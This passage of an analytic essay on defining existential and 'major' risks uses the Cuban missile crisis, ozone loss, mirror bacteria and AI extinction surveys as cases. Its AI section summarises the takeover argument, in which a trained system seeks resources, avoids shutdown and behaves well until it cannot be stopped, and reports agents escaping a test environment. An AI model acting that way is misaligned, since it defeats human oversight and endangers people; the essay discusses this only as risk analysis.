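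Greaves sees three ways to respond. One level might be the right one for this purpose, though we would need to say which and why. Or the notion of an existential catastrophe might be relative to a level, so that the same event counts as one in political science but perhaps not in psychology. Or we could drop macrotheoretical chances and return to evidential probability. She finds the first two plausible but undeveloped, and leans towards evidential probability because she thinks having to specify a level is an unhelpful complication. But she says that readers who mind the complication less, or are more troubled by catastrophes that are already in the evidence, might reasonably choose macrotheoretical chances.

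She is also defining "existential catastrophe", not "major risk". Someone could use evidential probability to decide which outcomes are existential catastrophes and still follow Garfinkel in calling a risk major only if the chance of such an outcome is high. But Garfinkel's definition has the same difficulty with levels. If war would have been an existential catastrophe and the threshold is 5%, the crisis was a major risk at the political scientist's level but not at the psychologist's. Two people could then disagree about whether it was major without either being wrong about the facts.

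### Chance in a deterministic world

Some philosophers think that macrotheoretical chances aren't really chances. In *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), Jonathan Schaffer argued that if the fundamental laws are deterministic, every chance is 0 or 1. His case rests on the roles chances are supposed to play, including guiding belief. Someone who knew the exact state of the world on 26 October 1962 and all the laws of physics, and who could do the calculation, could work out that there would be no war. It would be absurd for them to keep a credence of one third because a political theory gave that as the chance. If the objective chance of an event is the credence a fully informed person should have in it, the chance of war was 0.

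Luke Glynn replied in *Deterministic Chance* (2010) that sciences such as genetics and statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of huge numbers of particles, give probabilities we have every reason to treat as chances. These probabilities come from laws, explain what happens, and guide the expectations of people who know the relevant facts. Someone who knew the position of every particle should not base their expectations on a higher-level chance, just as someone who has glimpsed how a coin landed should not base theirs on the ordinary chance of heads.

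Christian List and Marcus Pivato developed a similar view in *Emergent Chance* (2015), using a mathematical model of levels. Two worlds may have the same history of governments, ships and people but differ in the positions of their particles. The laws of physics may then lead one to war and the other to peace. The shared history therefore has two possible futures, even though each exact history of the particles has only one. List and Pivato conclude that the future is open at the higher level of governments and people, not just unknown to us.

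So the disagreement is about whether exact knowledge of the particles counts as ordinary evidence. This knowledge is about the present, not the future, which favours Schaffer. Ismael describes chances as features of the world that, once known, make all other information about the past irrelevant. In a deterministic world, a one-half chance for a coin fails that test, because knowing the exact state of the hand and the coin would still help predict the toss. Against Schaffer, no historian or president could ever have such knowledge, and a concept of chance that allowed only 0 and 1 would be useless for describing coins or crises.

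If Schaffer is right and the world is also deterministic, no danger that humanity has survived was a major risk under the chance definition, however close it came to catastrophe. "Major risk" would then mean a catastrophe that is going to happen. Garfinkel's slot machines, which either always or never pay out, fit that meaning quite well. But he expects some of his billion replays to end differently, which doesn't fit it and requires something like the view of Glynn or of List and Pivato.

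### Ten crises

So far it has made little difference to decisions whether a 10% credence in war comes from a known 10% chance or from uncertainty about the chance, but it makes a large difference when the danger keeps recurring.

Suppose that every crisis between nuclear powers carries a known 10% chance of war, independent of how the others turn out. The chance of getting through ten crises in peace is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance of at least one war.

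Now suppose that people don't know the chance of war. They have a 20% credence that each crisis carries a 50% chance of war, and an 80% credence that it carries none, perhaps because leaders always back down. Their credence in war at the first crisis is again 10% (0.2 × 0.5). Over ten crises, their credence in at least one war is just under 20%, because ten crises would almost certainly lead to war if each carried a 50% chance, and would not if each carried none.

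Observers also learn from each peaceful outcome. Before the first crisis, they assign a 20% probability to crises being dangerous, with a 50% chance of war in each, and an 80% probability to crises being harmless. The probability that crises are dangerous and the first one ends peacefully is therefore 10%. After a peaceful ending, the credence that crises are dangerous falls from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. The credence in war at the next crisis is half of that, about 5.6%.

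| | Known 10% chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in war at the first crisis | 10% | 10% |
| Credence in at least one war in ten crises | 65% | 20% |
| Credence in war at the second crisis, if the first ends peacefully | 10% | 5.6% |
| Credence in war at the fourth crisis, if the first three end peacefully | 10% | 1.5% |

A government that only wanted to get through the next crisis should spend the same in both cases. But a treaty that prevented all ten crises would lower the probability of war by 65 percentage points in the known case and by 20 in the unknown case, so it would be worth more than three times as much if the chance were known. As with the sealed box, research is worth more in the unknown case, because a historian who could show which of the two possibilities is true would either save the government the cost of the treaty or show that the treaty is urgent.

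Anyone who calls a recurring danger major also has to say over what period. Suppose, for simplicity, that any war would be an existential catastrophe, and set the threshold for a major risk at 30%. With the known chance, a single crisis is not a major risk, but a policy that leads to ten of them is. With the unknown chance, people should be 20% confident that the risk is major whether they consider one crisis or ten.

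Crises differ, which weakens any inference from one to the next. The peaceful ending in 1962 is much better evidence about Kennedy and Khrushchev than about their successors. Partly because of that crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders. They later put up satellites, tightened control over their weapons, and built forces that could survive a first strike, so neither side had to fear losing everything by waiting. Other changes may have made things worse. Radchenko mentions that when Vladimir Putin was asked whether he could imagine himself in Khrushchev's place, he answered that he could not "under any circumstances".

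The absence of war isn't strong evidence even about the risk in 1962. Suppose a historian initially thinks the chance of war was equally likely to have been 40%, which is within Kennedy's range, or 1%. Peace had a 60% chance under the first figure and a 99% chance under the second. After learning that there was no war, the historian should still give the 40% figure about a 38% probability. The peaceful outcome alone therefore doesn't show that Kennedy was wrong.

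### What survivors can learn

One objection to learning even this much from peace is that anyone who looks back at 1962 is bound to find that humanity survived, since a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, sets out a general version of this problem and argues that it leads people to underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes that would have wiped out the observers. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already used the same idea against the strangelet argument from the Moon's survival.

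For nuclear war, the objection is much weaker than it seems, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If the chance of war is 50%, as in the example above, and one war in ten kills everybody, then out of 100 such crises, 50 end in peace, 45 in a war with survivors and 5 in extinction. If we ignore the 5 because nobody is left to look back on them, peace is the outcome in 50 of the remaining 95, or 53%. People who look back on peace have therefore learned almost as much as before, and their credence in war at the next crisis should be 5.8% instead of 5.6%. The objection, if it is sound, would stop them from learning anything and leave the figure at 10% only if every war killed everyone.

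Even then, it is disputed whether it is sound. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, hears the shots and finds that they have all missed. He couldn't have observed his own death, but his survival is still good evidence that they meant to miss. Similarly, someone alive in early October 1962 could be sure that *if* they were alive in November, there would have been no war that killed everyone. But they couldn't be sure that they would be alive in November, so surviving gave them new information. Teruji Thomas defends the use of the historical record on broadly similar grounds in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

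The reply is most convincing for people who lived through the crisis, because they had a credence beforehand and could revise it afterwards. It is harder to apply to someone born in 1990, who never waited to see how the crisis would end. But that person can still ask what an informed person should have believed in 1962 and how the peaceful ending should have changed that belief, and it isn't obvious why being born later should change their answer.

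Survivors can learn more from how narrowly they avoided a disaster than from the fact that they survived. If crises usually carried a high chance of war, the archives should contain many moments when only an accident prevented one. The events on the conning tower of B-59 matter for this reason. If a jammed lamp stopped Savitsky, most replays of that evening may have gone worse. If he lost his temper for a minute and an experienced colleague calmed him down, as would have happened on most other evenings too, the chance of war was much lower.

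## Ozone loss and mirror bacteria

A danger that nobody has noticed is a problem for any definition of "major" that depends on what people believe. In October 1962, when everyone who read a newspaper knew there might be a war, hardly anyone suspected that solvents and refrigerants were already thinning the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

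Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. CFCs hardly react with anything, so manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues found that the air still contained nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* quotes their conclusion that this was "no conceivable hazard".

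A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases would end up. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it, and then reacts with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. In 1982 its National Academy of Sciences forecast that CFC production at 1977 levels would eventually destroy 5 to 7% of the world's ozone, and the public lost interest. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

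Nobody had predicted this, and Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, explains why in *The Ozone Hole* (2004). The loss requires several conditions, which occur together over Antarctica. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in compounds that don't destroy ozone. The air has to be colder than about −80 °C for ice particles to form, and the compounds have to react with each other on the ice to release chlorine. Sunlight then has to return after the polar night to split this chlorine. Chlorine also has to be plentiful, because this kind of ozone loss increases with the square of the active chlorine, so six times the natural amount destroys ozone 36 times as fast. Finally, a stable ring of winds has to bring chlorine-rich air down from higher up.

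In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) asked how early anyone could have noticed the damage with today's satellites. They ran a climate model 16 times from 1950 and found that human-caused loss first stood out from natural variation in 1957, high over the tropics. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, rather than CFCs. It accounted for about 69% of the ozone-destroying pollution in 1950. Instruments that measured only the total ozone overhead would have missed the loss, because the loss in that total was at most half the size of the natural variation throughout the 1950s.

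### If industry had chosen bromine

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) argued that ozone loss could have been far worse. Bromine destroys ozone in much the same way as chlorine, but he put it at almost a hundred times as destructive per atom. It doesn't stay in harmless compounds for long, so it doesn't need Antarctic ice to release it. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he thought, there would have been catastrophic losses everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. He repeated the argument in a later interview, *Paul Crutzen*. Chemists would not yet have known enough to identify the problem, or had the techniques to make the critical measurements. Since nobody had thought about what chlorine or bromine would do in the ozone layer before 1974, he concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky".

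Bromine is scarcer than chlorine and costs more, so industry had good reasons to prefer chlorine that had nothing to do with ozone. The chance of a bromine disaster may therefore have been low all along. Avoiding it was still luck in the sense that nobody's foresight kept the chance low, which is enough to support Crutzen's point.

Mother Jones' *our lucky ozone escape* (2010) describes what a worldwide ozone hole might have done. People could hardly have gone outdoors without sunscreen and dark glasses, and the single-celled organisms at the base of the ocean food chain might have died off in large numbers. Bean and pea yields fall about 1% for every 1% increase in ultraviolet light, though this rate can't hold for large increases, because doubling the ultraviolet would then reduce yields to zero.

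Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that never restricted CFCs, with emissions growing by 3% a year as they had before regulation. By 2065, about two-thirds of that world's ozone was gone, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

Even that need not have been an existential catastrophe. People can cover up and grow some food under shelter. Sunlight also keeps making new ozone out of oxygen, so the layer recovers once the pollution clears. *Global Change and the Earth System*, the book that includes Crutzen's account of the hole, calls the damage reversible, but only slowly. With bromine, chemists would first have had to discover why crops were failing, and many people might have died in the meantime. But an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and it isn't clear why the harm would have been.

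### The warning about mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria might be worse than ozone loss, though nobody has made one. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that living things recognise each other's molecules largely by shape, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might mostly fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack or digest it. If it found enough food, it might spread through many ecosystems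 and infect a great many species, with no obvious way to remove it. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away, and said nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

Several of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had once wanted to create them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had held a grant for work towards a mirror cell, but dropped the project. The group wrote that they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and changed their minds as they examined the question.

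Scientists discussed the warning in 2025 at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror organisms. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, listed mirror life among its reasons for moving the clock closer to midnight and complained that there was still no international plan for dealing with it.

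Some objections concern timing. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules in China, argued in *Nature* that a whole mirror organism is too distant a prospect to justify stopping research on the molecules, which may be useful for long-lasting drugs. The *Science* group also wanted to protect that research, so the dispute is largely about how far short of a living cell scientists should stop. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium could feed itself well enough outside a laboratory to do much harm, but this is hard to settle because the most direct test would be to make one.

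### Belief and technology

In the years before the warning, biologists got better at building cells from their parts, which made it more likely that somebody would eventually make a mirror bacterium. Much more suddenly, some of them also came to believe that making one could be disastrous. This was a separate change, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a mirror bacterium, once made, would have a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of somebody making one by 2060, if nobody tried to prevent it, rose from 1% in 1990 to 20% in 2024. The chance of catastrophe then rose from 0.3% to 6%, while nearly everyone's credence in it stayed close to zero. These figures are invented, but the pattern would be the same with any others in which the technology improved.

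The warning may have strengthened belief in the risk while lowering the actual chance of catastrophe. If it persuades enough laboratories and funders to avoid this work, the chance of somebody making a mirror bacterium might fall from 20% to 5%, and the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 1.5%. Garfinkel's definition would still use the 6%, because it is based on what would happen by default, and heeding a warning counts as a special effort. So he could call mirror bacteria a major risk at a 5% threshold even if the warning had averted most of the danger.

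### Removing a risk by keeping quiet

In 1960 nobody knew the argument that CFCs could destroy ozone. Taken at face value, the credence definition implies that CFCs posed no risk then, however much ozone they were going to destroy. It also implies that Molina and Rowland created the risk by publishing their paper, just as Teller created one in 1942 by asking whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By the same definition, the National Academy reduced the risk in 1982 by issuing a reassuring forecast, three years before the British team reported the ozone hole. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, write that the threat proved far worse by the mid-1980s than scientists had forecast, which makes sense only if the threat was distinct from the forecast.

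A CFC manufacturer could have exploited this by bribing Molina and Rowland not to publish their paper. If nobody else had thought of the argument, he would have removed the risk more cheaply than by finding a safer refrigerant, and he could have gone on selling CFCs. Likewise, the 38 scientists could have kept mirror bacteria from becoming a major risk by saying nothing while other laboratories continued working towards making them.

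A defender might say that people should try to reduce the probability of catastrophe, not major risks as such. That is reasonable, but funders use lists of major risks to decide what to reduce, so they need a list that can't be shortened by bribing a chemist.

The definition could instead count what observers *would* believe if they knew the arguments. CFCs could then have been a risk in 1960, since a chemist who was shown Molina and Rowland's reasoning might well have been alarmed. But the result depends on which arguments are included. If the definition includes only arguments that someone has already thought of, CFCs still don't count as a risk in 1960, because nobody had yet thought of Molina and Rowland's. If it includes every sound argument that anyone could make from what people then knew, it no longer depends on what any real person believes and is more or less the evidence definition.

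Keeping quiet about a dangerous technology can lower the chance of catastrophe by not giving the idea to people who would misuse it, or raise that chance by leaving well-meaning researchers unaware of the danger. The *Science* group had to weigh these two possibilities against each other. Under the credence definition, both cases count the same, because nobody is worried in either.

### Evidence that nobody has put together

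The evidence definition may do better, because evidence can support a conclusion that nobody has drawn yet. Greaves also mentions that the definition could use the evidence of humanity as a whole rather than one person's.

Read that way, the definition works fairly well for mirror bacteria. Chemists had known about mirror-image molecules since Pasteur, immunologists knew that immune systems depend on molecular shape, and ecologists knew what happens to some species that escape their natural enemies. Nobody had seriously combined these facts, although *Wired* published one warning in 2010 under the headline "Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science — or Kill Us All". Bostrom's ideally reasonable observer would have combined them long before 2024, so the *Science* paper revealed a risk that the evidence already supported rather than creating one.

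But no such observer existed in 2015, since no biologist had read everything in immunology, chemistry and ecology and drawn every conclusion from it. If the evidence definition uses what real people could reasonably have worked out, mirror bacteria may not have been a major risk until somebody spent months on the question. If it uses what a perfect reasoner with everyone's evidence would conclude, a funder in 2015 couldn't have looked up either the evidential probability or the objective chance.

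Ozone loss is a harder case for the evidence definition because much of the evidence didn't exist in 1957. Nobody had measured how much CFC was building up in the air, and no satellite was watching the upper stratosphere. Even a perfect reasoner who knew everything humanity then knew might have thought serious ozone loss unlikely. On this definition, Lovelock's measurements helped to make CFCs a greater risk, even though he thought CFCs were harmless and the measurements added almost nothing to the air. The definition stops people from removing a risk by hiding an argument, but they could still remove one by never taking the measurements.

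### The secret dictatorship

Greaves extends her example of a dictatorship that only its inner circle knows to be permanent by supposing that everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and people only learn of it later. This follows directly from macrotheoretical chances. The takeover reduces the chance of recovery to nearly zero, so the discovery can't lower it much further.

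Using evidential probability can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 5 and immediate extinction 0. Before the discovery, people's evidence supports a credence of 10% that the regime is permanent, so the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. Afterwards it supports a credence of 99%, and the expected value falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. This loss of about 93% would make the discovery an existential catastrophe even by Greaves's stricter standard of 90%.

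Greaves avoids this by asking what the discovery would *cause* rather than what it would indicate. A falling barometer indicates a storm but doesn't cause one, and finding evidence of a permanent regime likewise doesn't make the regime permanent. She therefore takes each possibility that people's evidence leaves open and asks what would follow if the discovery happened in that case. A permanent regime would stay permanent, and if the regime isn't permanent, people have found misleading evidence and could still overthrow it. The probability of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value at 90.5, so the discovery is no longer a catastrophe. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging.

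Greaves doesn't think the wrong verdict would do much practical harm. If people counted the discovery as a catastrophe, they might seem to have a reason to avoid it, but plausibly they couldn't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. She just prefers to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe and not a catastrophe itself.

The takeover is also a catastrophe under her method, provided that the event being assessed is a *permanent* takeover. If freedom was worth 100 beforehand, a permanent takeover destroys 95% of that value. If people consider only "a takeover", and on their evidence it has a 10% probability of being permanent, the expected loss is 9.5%, which is far too small to count as a catastrophe.

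Imaging does not settle how likely a permanent takeover is, which is what Garfinkel's definition is about. Greaves can correctly identify which event was the catastrophe without using chances, but she would still need chances to say how much danger people were in while the secret was kept.

### Dangers that nobody can list

Nobody could have used the chance definition to list CFCs as a major risk in 1950, or mirror bacteria in 2000, because people have to think of a risk before they can ask how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The other definitions wouldn't have helped either, but the chance definition implies that a list could be incomplete even if the people who made it had reasoned perfectly. Crutzen (2001), in *Emission to kill*, asked what other surprises the environment might hold and whether anyone could predict them, and called these important but difficult questions.

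Toby Ord tries to allow for such surprises in *The Precipice*. He imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, and thinks they would have missed most of the risks in his book. He therefore includes unforeseen risks from human activity in his list and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from them at about 1 in 30 over the next century. That is more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war and the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics. He has less evidence for this estimate than for the other two, because nobody can study a danger that hasn't been identified.

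With an entry like this, a discovery doesn't have to increase the total risk. If some of the 1 in 30 was for dangers like mirror bacteria, identifying them should move some of it to a new line. The total should rise only if the new danger is worse than the entry allowed for.

But we can't tell from the entry whether any unforeseen risk is major. A total of about 1 in 30 could come from 33 undiscovered dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's prospects, or from a 10% probability that there is a single undiscovered danger with a one-in-three chance of doing so. At a threshold of 10%, the first case contains no major risk, and the second has a 10% probability of containing one.

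A funder also can't use the 1 in 30 figure to decide which chemical to ban or which experiment to stop, but can use it to justify paying for research that might reveal a danger nobody has thought of yet. Crutzen took the ozone hole as proof of how much measurements matter. British scientists could recognise the hole in 1985 because they had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, when nobody had reason to expect one.

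## Expert opinion on extinction from AI

Hardly anyone had an opinion about damage to the ozone layer in 1957, but thousands of people have told researchers how likely they think AI is to end humanity. Their answers should make the credence definition easier to apply to AI, because nobody has to guess what observers believe. Anyone using the definition still has to specify which observers count, because their answers differ widely.

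The usual argument for worrying starts with AI companies' attempts to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task. The companies shape a system's behaviour by training rather than by writing out its goals in full, so it may end up pursuing something slightly different from what they intended, and they have no reliable way to check. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off. A system that could work this out might behave well until nobody could stop it. If it were also far more capable than people, people might never regain control, and would either die out or permanently lose any say over their future.

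Some of this has begun to look less hypothetical. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, evidence that a dangerous mechanism exists isn't yet evidence that it can lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control.

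### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report from Portfolio, gives the main figures. In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before. About 10% responded, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The group's main question was how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher.

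These answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and opinion may have changed since. Only 34% of the researchers said in 2024 that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that opinion has changed.

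The previous survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median answer to the same main question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median doubled in 14 months, although the share of respondents who answered at least 10% rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. A shift of about four percentage points was enough to double the median because many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%.

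In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting things like elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. Among fifteen specialists in existential risk generally, the median was 4.75%. Hardly anyone changed their mind, although the institute had offered money for persuading others.

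The Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel a different question in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 10% probability that, if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid, AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress was slow, the median was 2%. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, so anyone who gives 10% to such a catastrophe should give less to extinction. But the question doesn't cover an AI that takes permanent control without killing many people.

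The table shows whether AI would be a major risk if we treated each group's median as its credence. It leaves out the 2026 panel, which wasn't asked about an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Median | Major at a 10% threshold? | Major at a 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | Exactly at the threshold | Yes |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Existential risk specialists, 2022 | 4.75% | No | Yes |
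| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | No | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | No | No |

### Means and wording

If we used the mean instead of the median, both surveys of AI researchers would make AI a major risk at the 10% threshold. The mean is higher because a few people give very high answers. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. The median represents a typical researcher's view, while the mean is what someone should believe if they think each of the ten is equally likely to be right. The credence definition doesn't specify which to use.

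The wording of the question matters too. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave people different versions of the extinction question. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advances, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. When it asked only about those outcomes resulting from people being unable to control AI, 51% did. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure shouldn't be higher, but the gap is small enough to be chance. A third version covered only the next hundred years and produced the often-quoted mean of 14.4%.

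A larger gap appeared when the same survey asked everyone to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the worst outcome a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the main question, although the worst outcome should cover at least as many bad futures. Grace and colleagues also mention another study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events. People who have never considered whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million may not have a definite credence for a survey to measure.

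O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for a probability because they think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers to take a survey, which 7.6% started, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents what *one thing* about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think that AI has a 10% probability of ending humanity and still worry more about something they consider almost certain. But newspapers could reach opposite conclusions about whether AI researchers fear extinction, depending on which survey they used.

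The same number can refer to very different events. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put a 10% probability on AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, unless safeguards improve. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing *everyone* within a decade. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying "nobody knows how to estimate it". People probably choose 10% so often partly because it is a round number that sounds serious but not hysterical.

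### People who have heard the arguments

The credence definition counts observers who know the arguments, which seems to exclude most of the public. In a 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity. The definition may also exclude most AI researchers, since only 10.3% of those in the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that is smarter than people. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people with an ideological interest in the subject didn't dominate the survey, but it also means that the survey mostly measured the credence of people who hadn't studied the question closely.

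We could count only those who had. They gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so AI would be more likely to qualify as a major risk. But people don't end up in this group at random. Someone who finds the argument frightening is more likely than someone who finds it silly to read more about it, take a job in AI safety and answer a survey about it. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

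Survey response rates can differ greatly between groups. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom about when AI would reach human level. Of the people at a conference on building human-level AI, 64% answered, compared with 31% of everyone invited. The response rate outside that conference must have been about 22%.

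For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers have a 30% credence in catastrophe and the other 800 have a 2% credence. Their mean credence is 7.6%. If a quarter of the worried researchers answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the respondents are 50 of the worried researchers and 80 of the others, and their mean credence is 12.8%. AI would then be a major risk at the 10% threshold among respondents, but not among the researchers as a whole. The response rate is 13%, about the same as in the real surveys. The median is 2% in both groups, which is one reason to prefer it.

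AI Impacts tried to limit nonresponse bias in its 2023 survey by paying participants and revealing little about the subject beforehand. It also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely, but nobody knows how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

Selection can also make a group look too calm. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. If others like him leave, a survey of the remaining staff will find less worry. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Some researchers at these companies give very high estimates in public. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists one of more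 than 10% within a decade, one of about 50% with no time limit, and one of 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. These researchers chose to speak out, so we can't infer their colleagues' views from their estimates.

A more basic reply is that people who have studied a danger may understand it better. People trust lung doctors' opinion of smoking even though those who care about lungs are more likely to become lung doctors. It would also be odd to prefer the opinion of people who have never considered the argument. The best evidence for telling knowledge from selection comes from people who changed their minds. Kate Adamala's warning about mirror bacteria carries extra weight because she had wanted to help make them. The 2022 tournament provided little evidence of this kind about AI, because few sceptics became worried and few worried people calmed down after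 months of argument.

A later study by the tournament's organisers helps to explain why. It compared a "concerned" group, which put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%, with a sceptical group, which put it at 0.1%. The concerned group thought it important that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups disagree partly about what counts as good evidence, so learning more about AI wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement.

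Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with nine in ten of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doesn't regard these answers as independent judgements or even as beliefs, since the models have probably learned from published surveys. Although the models have read more of the arguments than anyone, counting their answers alongside those surveys would mean counting the people surveyed twice.

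### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these probabilities. They ask how a forecaster could justify one to a skeptic. Past frequencies won't help, because extinction caused by AI is too unlike anything that has happened before. A good theory could help, as it does for asteroids, but nobody has one for how AI and attempts to govern it will develop. That leaves the forecasters' own judgements, which differed widely in 2022. A quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

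A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reports the true probabilities, and the other does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, to show reliably which forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody can detect a tendency to overestimate small risks.

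That goes too far. The number is so large because the two forecasters in the calculation predict different events. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and only the thousand or so for events with a probability below 1% would matter. Someone could collect that many. But a forecaster who did well on floods and bank failures might still be hopeless at predicting AI, so the more important part of the criticism holds.

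Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy, because a government should be able to justify its decisions to the people they burden. "Some forecasters said 10%" is a poor justification for stopping a company from releasing an AI model. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess that the risk is low enough to ignore. Estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is 10% can't show that it is one in a million either. Since the government still has to decide, it may do better to look for measures that would be worth taking across most of that range.

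Their criticism does not weaken the credence definition, because a researcher's 10% is a credence even if it is only a guess. Under that definition, a guess counts as much as a careful calculation.

### Two numbers instead of one

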